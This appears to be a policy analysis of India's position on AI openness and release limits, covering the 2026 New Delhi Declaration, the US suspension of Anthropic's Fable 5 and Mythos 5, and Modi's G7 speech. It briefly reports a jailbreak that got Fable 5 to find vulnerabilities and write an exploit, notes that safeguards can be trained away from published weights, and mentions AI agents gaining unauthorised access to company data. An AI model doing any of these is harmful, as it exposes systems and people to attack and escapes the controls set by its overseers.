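On 19 February 2026, Modi asked countries to share their code. Governments had apparently already settled the text of the New Delhi Declaration, which made much more modest requests, and they endorsed it on 21 February. The declaration doesn't oblige any country to publish or withhold a model, and India could sign a ban on releasing the most capable models without contradicting it.

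### The seven pillars

The full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars, or "chakras". Under each, governments acknowledge the value of something and mention at least one related initiative.

| Pillar | What governments acknowledge | Attached initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
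| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions, suitable policies | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | Wider availability of research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration that helps people adopt AI | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
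| Human capital | Training, AI literacy and reskilling | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable AI | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

Almost any government could sign the Declaration. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. Governments "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge that the initiatives exist without agreeing to their contents, so a country could endorse the Declaration and ignore the Charter. The firmest promise is to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and even that is qualified by a reminder to respect national sovereignty.

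The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "model". Readers can only infer the signatories' views on releasing dangerous models from one sentence about open source and a short passage about security.

### Open source "where appropriate"

The New Delhi Declaration's sentence on open source says that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can make AI systems easier to scale, replicate and adapt. No government makes a commitment based on this claim.

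"Applications" is narrower than "models". A start-up could publish all the code for an app that advises farmers, even if the app sends every question to a closed American model. That would be an open-source AI application, and a ban on releasing weights would not affect it. "Other accessible AI approaches" is broader and could easily include a cheap subscription to a hosted service.

The Declaration doesn't specify who decides where openness is appropriate, so presumably each government decides for itself. The wording would allow an Indian official to accept a ban by arguing that openness is not appropriate for a model that helps people build weapons, or to oppose one by arguing that openness is appropriate for everything Indian developers publish.

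Others have described it more generously. The *AI Openness Report* (2026) from OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, says the official press release highlighted the importance of open-source and accessible AI systems. Mittal treats the sentence as India's attempt to win international backing for its long-standing preference for open source, though she notes that the signatories endorsed openness only where circumstances warrant it. If that was India's aim, it achieved little, because the signatories have not promised to defend open weights and India could not hold them to this sentence if they later supported a ban.

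The declaration's sentence on open source appears under economic growth. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, welcomed it on economic grounds, arguing that countries gain most in the long run from spreading a technology widely and that open source helps them do so. The signatories did not adopt Modi's earlier claim that sharing code makes AI safer, and the declaration's security passage doesn't mention open source.

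### The security passage

Under "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks" that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". A law against releasing dangerous weights could count as such a framework, but its supporters would have to explain how it enabled innovation.

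It is unclear what the signatories meant by "security in AI systems". The phrase could mean protecting a bank's model from hackers, or protecting people from someone who uses a model to attack the bank. A ban on releasing weights concerns the second problem. The passage covers an AI system's whole "lifecycle", which must include its release, but the signatories say only that it remains important to understand the "potential security aspects" better. This is milder than India's 2025 Guidelines, which listed loss of control over AI among the main risks.

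### The draft of 10 February

EU delegations received a draft of the declaration nine days before Modi spoke. It appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a restricted paper for the working party on telecommunications. The draft's open-source sentence and security passage match the final version word for word. Officials later corrected some spelling and grammar, and replaced a blank for the number of countries with a list of endorsers. Nothing politicians or company executives said at the summit changed the substance.

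The Council described this draft as "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, and any argument about "where appropriate" must have taken place before 10 February. It is unclear whether India proposed those words or accepted them to satisfy a more cautious government. The answer would help predict India's response to a ban. If India proposed the words, it was already willing to qualify its support for openness. If it gave way to another government, they show only that it cared more about getting signatures than about the wording.

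### Who endorsed it

Reports of the number of endorsers differ mainly because more countries joined later. The first count, on 21 February, was 86 countries and two international organisations (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). By 6 March the total was 91 (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, 2026). The foreign ministry's list had 92 names on 31 May: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A late-April copy from an Indian embassy has only 89, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, probably because the embassy had not updated its list (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

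China endorsed the Declaration although, according to OpenUK, it had no representatives at the summit. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. This breadth of support is a diplomatic success for India and a sign of how little the Declaration demands.

The list is weaker evidence that India can lead the Global South. It includes only 12 African countries, and Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and Vietnam are missing. Those four governments may have stayed off it for reasons unconnected with AI, but India can't claim the support of the developing world as a bloc.

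### Why the United States signed

The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the New Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the New Delhi text refers repeatedly to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and suggests that Washington may support such cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". That position was compatible with signing because the Declaration creates no governing body or binding rules.

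American officials also used the summit to promote a programme for exporting American AI, under which partner countries would build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models. The declaration's support for "wide-scale adoption" suits that programme. India also joined Pax Silica that week, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for chips and AI.

Brazil wanted a text that Washington would have found much harder to accept. According to *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026), President Lula hoped to use the event to defend multilateralism, meaning rules that governments negotiate together, usually through the UN. The Declaration doesn't mention multilateralism or the UN, and calls instead for "multistakeholder engagement", which gives companies a part in governance alongside states. Lula reportedly hesitated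 before endorsing the Declaration.

In 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India, called on the UN to lead on global AI rules. The declaration from the summit India hosted a year later left this out. India may never have cared much about the UN's role, or it may have given that up in exchange for American support. Either way, the omission suggests that India would not fight hard for an international ban that Washington rejected, but it is weaker evidence of what India would do if Washington itself proposed one.

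### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The Charter came from a working group of more than 30 countries under Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at India's statistics ministry. The notes to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast, list members' concerns: a few countries have most of the computing power, good data is hard to get, and many governments depend on foreign platforms. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an Indian think tank's commentary, 22 countries signed the Charter. That is about a quarter of the countries that endorsed the Declaration.

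NeGD (2026), the government's digital agency, describes the Charter's purpose in general terms, saying it promotes wider access to "computing resources, datasets and AI models". Access to models could again mean either downloadable weights or a cheap hosted service, and a release ban would rule out only downloadable weights for models above its threshold. The Declaration adds that the Charter should work "while respecting national laws", so a signatory that banned the release of dangerous weights at home could probably still claim to be honouring the Charter.

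The same working group produced MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models, so that each country doesn't have to start from nothing. Garg compared it to India's digital identity and payment systems. In May, three months after the summit, he still described the real work as just beginning.

### The two Commons

The Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons have similar names but different purposes. The Impact Commons is a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, had described an "open-source repository of AI solutions" for farming, health care and education, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. NeGD now calls it a repository of "use cases and success stories",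 which a health ministry could learn from but couldn't install as software. Singh had also said India would propose a common fund to support such projects, but the Declaration doesn't include one.

The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools for testing AI systems and making them safer. According to CPPR, these will include benchmarks, methods for auditing systems and reducing bias, and tools for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group is to meet twice a year, and contributions are voluntary. A government in Nigeria or Tanzania, for example, could use the shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system treats people fairly before buying it, instead of relying on the seller's word.

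By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed this framework, including Brazil, France, Japan and the UK. The United States had not, even though the framework imposes no obligations on its members.

The Commons was not ready at the time of the summit. On 17 February the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called it "forthcoming" and asked developers to submit open-source tools for it by 31 March. The leaders of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, promised to contribute, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026). It is unclear how much either Commons has done since.

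The Trusted AI Commons could eventually help India apply a capability threshold, which would require tests to decide which models were too dangerous to release. But that does not seem to have been the plan. Before the summit, Singh had described the Commons as a way to deal with bias, deepfakes and the watermarking of AI-generated content. India already regulates or worries about bias and deepfakes at home, and a small model can cause both.

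Basu (2026), in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, sees these platforms as part of a pattern he calls "repository diplomacy". India offered a similar collection for digital public infrastructure when it led the G20, and has proposed a cybersecurity portal at the UN. Basu argues that such projects let India act as a leader of the Global South without taking a position that might damage its relations with any major power. His argument explains the Declaration well, and suggests that India would try to avoid taking sides on a release ban, perhaps by offering a voluntary register or shared tests. Basu doesn't discuss such a ban, and India could find it harder to stay neutral if one applied to models its own companies were using.

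### The companies' commitments

The Indian government also drew up the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary as well. They were endorsed by 13 AI companies and other developers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket among the endorsers, alongside large foreign companies.

Their first commitment is to study how people use AI. Each company is supposed to remove users' identities from its data, combine the results, and produce evidence about jobs, skills and productivity that governments can use. The companies should publish their findings by the next summit. Studying use is much easier for a company that hosts its model than for one that publishes the weights. Sarvam can study how people use its own service, but it can't study everyone who has downloaded Sarvam-105B.

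Under the second commitment, companies will test their models in more languages and in the settings where people use them. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a clear but non-binding requirement and credits years of research and advocacy for it. The commitment is probably the summit's most useful promise. A company that tests in Hindi or Tamil might also discover that some of its safeguards work only in English.

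Neither commitment concerns dangerous capabilities or decisions about release. India had the world's leading AI companies in New Delhi and wrote the commitments itself. It could have asked them to commit, also voluntarily, to testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks before publishing its weights. India's choice to focus on usage data and languages is better evidence of its priorities than the Declaration, whose wording had to suit about 90 governments.

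Outsiders sometimes confuse these documents. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* says the Declaration emphasizes transparency, real-world usage data and multilingual models, but the Declaration mentions none of them. The usage data and language testing are part of the companies' commitments.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain as a closed meeting about AI's most extreme risks. The table draws on Carnegie Endowment (2026), Brookings, and the end of the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

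| Summit | Theme | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safety | The main subject, including risks to human existence |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety | Still central, on a broader agenda |
| Paris, 2025 | Action | Less prominent; the statement's closing plans mention risks to reliable information |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Impact | Discussed at side sessions; absent from the Declaration |

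India co-hosted the Paris summit and was one of the countries that signed its statement, so it had accepted the change of direction before it took charge of the series. Open source, meanwhile, became more prominent. Hardly any delegation mentioned it at Bletchley, according to OpenUK, but New Delhi had dozens of events about it.

Several critics objected to how the summit series had changed. Just before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reframing Impact* that the original vision of a safety summit had become diluted. Sinha (2026) wrote in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the move away from safety and regulation he had noticed in Paris reached its "logical conclusion" in New Delhi. Brookings called the New Delhi event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

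The organisers instead defended the summit's openness to the public. S. Krishnan of MeitY said they had tried to democratise it and give more people access to leading thinkers, and about 300,000 people came. NeGD presents the summit as a step from discussing AI in the abstract to using it. These are reasonable aims for a developing country, whose citizens may lose more from being unable to use AI than from its rarer dangers. But they don't explain why the Declaration didn't include even a sentence about those dangers.

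The claim to have democratised the event is also open to challenge. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed opening the summit to the public but criticised excluding civil society groups from the main discussions. The chief executives' roundtable had 16 members, all from financially powerful companies, and OpenUK complained that open-source developers had no place there either. So open-source developers, whom a release ban would affect most directly, had little influence in the summit's top-level discussions, even though the summit praised their work.

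Chandrasekhar and Ávila criticise the Declaration from the opposite side to the safety advocates. They want governments to support open-source AI with money and rules, and they found no concrete commitment in it to do so. They write that recent trade agreements, including one between India and the United States, do contain real obligations to protect trade secrets and commercial digital services. In the agreements they compare, India has bound itself in those areas but not on open weights.

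### Safety discussions at the summit

The New Delhi summit addressed safety mostly outside the negotiated text. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, presented its latest edition. A series of sessions on international safety coordination ended with a discussion among ministers, leaders of international organisations and safety experts.

NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes that discussion as an attempt to work out how developing countries could shape safety standards together "rather than remain rule-takers". NeGD adds that this account does not necessarily reflect its own policy. The participants' complaint was about who makes the rules, so it is compatible with strict rules. A ban would address part of that complaint if India and other developing countries had a real share in setting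 the threshold, but not if American or European officials wrote it alone.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the clearest warning about open models at the summit. He said that capable open-source biology models could soon help people create new pathogens, and called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, pointed out that open-source competitors threaten OpenAI's profits. She is right to be suspicious of his motives, but the models he described could still be dangerous.

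### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Mittal thinks the Swiss may continue India's work on openness. Swiss policymakers see open source as a practical way to avoid dependence on foreign technology, and the country has its own open-source model, Apertus. Mittal expects delegates to discuss whether countries can treat such models as shared infrastructure, and perhaps whether governments should by default publish the code they pay for.

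The companies' findings on AI use are also due by then, which will be the first easy test of whether anyone kept the promises made in New Delhi. A host that pays for an open model seems more likely to put sharing on the agenda than limits on release. Supporters of a ban who want to use the Geneva summit will probably have to persuade other governments before the text circulates, because almost nothing was left to negotiate by the time leaders arrived in New Delhi.

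## The US suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and India's answer at the G7

On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered the American company Anthropic to stop letting foreigners use its two newest models. Indian users lost access, although Washington did not aim the order at India, which had recently joined an American-led technology group and won early access to Anthropic's strongest model for cyber defence. The Indian government's response, including Modi's speech at the G7 summit five days later, is the best available evidence of how India behaves when another country decides who may use a dangerous model.

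### India's position before the order

India joined the supply-chain group Pax Silica at the New Delhi summit. The group covers critical minerals as well as chips, partly because China dominates the minerals market. Officials call it a pact for economic and military security rather than a trade agreement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

India's interest in Anthropic grew in April, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release. Instead, it offered staged access to vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws.

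The Indian government first reacted with alarm. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, held a meeting about the threat to banks and told them to protect their systems, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Meanwhile, the Indian digital payments companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent pressed Anthropic to let them use Mythos to test their own systems, as Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports.

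On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and NDTV's *India joins select countries with access to Anthropics' Claude Mythos Preview* lists India among those countries. Fewer than ten Indian organisations received access at first. They included government agencies and private firms, according to unnamed sources in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

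The government and these companies asked Anthropic to include them among the users it trusted with Mythos, but they don't seem to have asked it to publish the model's weights. So India could tolerate a developer keeping a dangerous model closed, at least while Indians had some prospect of using it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners.

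Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The order applied by nationality, so it covered an Indian engineer in California as well as one in Bengaluru. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities and switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

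Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no details of how they might do so. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards.

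Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

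Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, although it says that testers at the Commerce Department also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If its results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from downloadable models. The results don't show that Mythos 5 itself was harmless, and Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

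*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), says that requiring a licence for every foreigner on military-intelligence grounds was "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

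The US government could suspend the models only because Anthropic hosted them. If the weights had been public, Indian companies and the intelligence services that worried Lutnick could have kept using their copies.

### What Indian users lost

The immediate damage was modest, mainly because the models had been released only three days earlier. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, had just agreed to give 50,000 employees access to Claude, but it could keep using Anthropic's earlier models, according to Mint. Analysts told Business Today (2026) that they expected no immediate disruption to Indian IT firms. Most of these firms' projects with Anthropic were still in early stages, and most large firms also worked with other suppliers.

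Cybersecurity companies had more to lose. Neehar Pathare, who runs 63SATS Cybertech, said Indian businesses would need weeks instead of hours to repair vulnerabilities. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes him as explaining that banks had been designing automated tests around the models and would have to return to older tools and manual reviews. He was probably exaggerating, since a bank that is still designing a system does not yet depend on it. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security company, thought the loss of Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback.

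It is unclear whether Indian organisations lost all access to Mythos. Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models, so Mythos Preview, the version it had offered to Indian organisations on 2 June, should have stayed available. Indian newspapers generally wrote about "Mythos" without distinguishing between the versions. If the organisations kept the preview, they temporarily lost a better tool but could still look for flaws.

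The order did more harm to India's confidence in its suppliers. Most Indian startups build applications on foreign models, and Mint pointed out that these applications would stop working if a government cut off the models they run on. A later Mint column objected that Indian institutions had been subject to "a directive from a government it did not answer to".

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, but neither side published it. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* predicted that Indian organisations on the list would regain access, citing India's membership of Pax Silica. But Anthropic describes the organisations approved that day as American, which suggests that none were Indian.

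Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government about giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

On 6 July, Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. That conflicts with Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer. Most likely, the formal restriction had ended but Anthropic would not add foreign users without American agreement. Either way, an Indian agency waiting for Mythos 5 still had no access to it.

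CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, finally received access to Mythos in autumn 2026, though it isn't clear which version. A senior official told The Indian Express that CERT-In was testing the model only on small sets of data because it was worried about sending sensitive information to a model on someone else's servers. The agency may widen the tests if these go well, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

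CERT-In had reasons to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that AI agents, which The Indian Express identified as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If an Indian agency used Mythos to scan the country's power grid, it would be sending an American company a list of the grid's weaknesses. CERT-In could avoid that problem by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights.

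### Diplomacy, Indian models or Chinese ones

Indian officials responded to the order mainly through diplomacy. Two days after it, a senior official told Das and Aryan that India would raise the matter with Washington, but that companies would have to deal with their lost revenue themselves. S. Krishnan of MeitY then asked at a Pax Silica summit in Washington how America planned to make its models a reliable source of technology. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*.

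Krishnan received an assurance that the Americans would not cut off technology once they had provided it. He seems to have received it only in conversation, and it includes no promise to provide a model. The American official he met, Jacob Helberg, spoke publicly of a "gradual, measured approach". Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering reviewing models before release, and he did not object to this. He complained about sudden and unexplained decisions but did not dispute that the American government could restrict an American model.

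Two outside experts wanted something firmer. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek the treatment given to allies, or at least a transparent system for trusted partners based on agreements such as Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, who had earlier defended the IndiaAI Mission's small teams, warned that case-by-case approval would turn access into a bargaining chip. Their worry was reasonable because selective release was becoming more common. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a request from the US government, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

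Founders and technology executives argued for Indian models. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam AI said anyone whose main technological advantage has "external control loops" must accept being vulnerable, according to Financial Express. His company would benefit if the government agreed with him, but the order had just proved him right. Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, also said India would have to become self-reliant, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*.

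The obstacle was money. Paras Chopra, who runs the AI research lab Lossfunk, described building a model like Fable as "a compute and funding game". *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion a year. That is about 24 times the average annual budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which has struggled to spend even its existing allocation.

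A third group favoured open models, including Chinese ones. Etisha Garg of Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool, predicted that more developers would turn to open models to escape decisions made by a few companies. She said regulation should target misuse, not users' nationalities. By July, Indian companies were considering two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Bindra said these could run more cheaply on Indian computers and that users could fine-tune them fully, but he warned that Washington might see their widespread adoption as a political signal. India therefore has some reason to limit its use of Chinese weights even if no treaty restricts them.

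### What became policy

By late 2026, the government had acted on the cheaper proposals.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Apparent outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover access through diplomacy | Indian officials | Fable 5 returned for all users; CERT-In received Mythos months later |
| Agree on clear rules for trusted countries | Narendran and Bindra | Spoken American assurances, but no published rules |
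| Test critical code without Mythos | MeitY | In operation by early July |
| Find the gaps in India's AI strategy | The central government | It gave the task to NITI Aayog, with no published result |
| Spend ₹500 billion a year on AI | People in the public debate | No sign of adoption |
| Use open or Chinese models | Developers and some experts | Companies considered them, but the government announced no such policy |

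The testing programme was the most practical change. CERT-In set up a "sandbox", an isolated system where it could use other models to search code for vulnerabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Krishnan said these models were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. He didn't explain how he measured this or which models he meant, so they may have included both open-weight models and models rented from other foreign companies. MeitY also encouraged departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

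Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government planned to use the recommendations from NITI Aayog's review either to expand the IndiaAI Mission or to start a new programme. But officials were already planning a larger second phase of the Mission before the American order, and that phase had apparently not begun by November. The order gave supporters of Indian models a better argument, but so far it has not brought them much more money.

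### Modi's statement at the G7

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. India is not a member, but Modi spoke on the last day at a session on the "safe, rapid and efficient rollout" of AI. The same day, G7 leaders discussed access to frontier models with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies, including one Indian company. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) mentions reports that this meeting produced a US-led programme for "trusted partners".

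Modi did not mention the United States, Anthropic or the suspension. He praised human-centred AI, cited the Pope in support, and spoke about protecting children from deepfakes and exploitation. He then turned to frontier models and cybersecurity, and this part of the speech reads most like an answer to the American order.

He said that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, and that India has therefore always viewed cyberspace as a "Global Public Good". He said access to "these important AI technologies" should be "broad and inclusive", and that "democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical information infrastructure, according to the official text from PMIndia.

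The premise of this argument applies to every country, but its conclusion covers only democracies. If an insecure network anywhere endangers everyone, then an undemocratic country's power grid needs protection too. Modi gave no reason for leaving such countries out. An obvious reason is that a model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them, but saying so would have meant admitting that access could be too broad.

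He also justified access by a particular use, defending important systems, which closely fits Project Glasswing. This argument is much narrower than the one he made in February, when he wanted code to be open so that millions of young people could improve it. The June statement doesn't mention open source, code or weights.

### The four suggestions

Modi first proposed that AI systems be "safe-by-design", with safety as a basic element from the start. This is harder to achieve for a published model than for a hosted one. If Anthropic published the model behind Fable 5, for example, anyone running it could leave out the classifiers and train away its remaining refusals, producing something close to Mythos 5. A strict reading of Modi's principle would therefore count against releasing such a model's weights. He didn't draw that conclusion, or say what should happen to a model that fails to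 meet the principle.

His second suggestion was common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. He said that "common global rules" in civil aviation and maritime transport had benefited all countries, and that these fields held lessons for developing and deploying AI.

In aviation, countries agree on minimum safety standards through a UN agency. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it meets them, and other countries accept the certificate. Shipping works similarly. The country whose flag a ship flies certifies it, and officials in foreign ports can detain a ship that doesn't meet the standards. Both systems are binding and require approval before use, but national authorities do most of the approving, under rules they helped to write.

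This division of power might suit India. An Indian regulator would assess Indian models against an international standard, and no other government could change that standard overnight, as Washington had just changed the rules for Anthropic. The comparison with aviation fails for published weights, because no authority can withdraw them the way it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Regulators would have to do all their checks before release, and the checks would mean little unless some models failed them.

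Modi probably did not intend to propose a licensing system. He spoke only of drawing lessons, and MeitY had advised Indian regulators against mandatory approvals the year before. Later in June, Krishnan said it was "still time for innovation" and not yet time to regulate, but that India would not hesitate to regulate if needed. Still, the two industries Modi chose for his comparison run on binding rules. Diplomats who wanted India to accept limits on release could fairly quote the comparison back to him, and it is more useful to them than anything in the New Delhi Declaration.

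The third suggestion, for cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud, largely repeated his earlier proposals and has little to do with the most capable models.

Finally, Modi said that the benefits of AI must reach all countries of the Global South. He asked for access to the models themselves only for democracies, so the benefits he sought for developing countries need not include access to a model like Mythos.

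### Open weights or a place in the group

If Modi meant what he said about access for democracies, India was asking for a place in a restricted group, not for open weights. A developer cannot publish a model only to democracies, so restricting access by type of government requires someone to keep the weights private and choose the users.

India's conduct before and after the speech fits the narrower reading better than a more generous one, in which access for democracies was the least Modi would accept. India had joined Glasswing, sought assurances as a "trusted partner", and kept asking for Mythos until CERT-In got it. The generous reading has some support, since Modi had just called for "broad and inclusive" access and made a point about shared security. He may have named democracies because he was speaking to a room full of their leaders. ThePrint's *‘AI must empower people, protect human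 dignity’* (2026) carries the official account of Modi's meeting with President Trump at the summit, which covers trade, defence and strategic technologies but doesn't mention access to AI models.

A restricted group could also share weights. Anthropic or another developer could install a model on a government's secure computers, under a contract that forbids copying. That would address CERT-In's worry about sending data abroad, and the model would keep working if the US government changed its mind. A ban on publishing weights could allow such private transfers, although each installation would be another place someone might steal the model from. Surprisingly, India does not seem to have asked for this arrangement, which fits its needs well.

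Rishi Bal, chief executive of BharatGen, had explained in February why access alone might not satisfy India. He defined sovereignty as guaranteed access to AI, knowledge of what has gone into it, and the ability to adapt it, or to "have the keys", according to The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026). A place in Glasswing offers none of these, because the American government can still interrupt the service and Anthropic keeps control of the models.

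Modi's June statement is difficult to reconcile with his February call to share AI with the world. In February he criticised countries that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it confidentially, but four months later he asked for India to be included when they shared it selectively. The two positions are consistent if India wants most AI to be open but accepts tighter control of models that can attack computer networks, which is close to what supporters of a release threshold want. But Modi has never said this. A less flattering explanation is that India argues for openness in general and takes privileged access when it can get it.

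A rule that covered only democracies could lose India support elsewhere. It would exclude China, Russia and Iran, which had all endorsed India's declaration in February, along with many undemocratic developing countries. Someone would also have to decide which countries qualify. In June 2026 that would have been the United States, whose sudden order had sent Krishnan to Washington to ask for guarantees.

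## India's record on international limits to dangerous technology

At the G7, Modi asked for a share in a technology that its owners wanted to restrict. India has made similar requests before, for nuclear fuel and missile parts, and it has signed a treaty that required it to destroy weapons it already had. In the best-known cases, India accepted limits that bind every country and refused those that don't, and people often sum up its record this way. A few cases that are closer to a ban on releasing model weights don't fit this pattern.

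### The nuclear treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets countries keep nuclear weapons only if they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. All other members must agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the five promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, but with no timetable.

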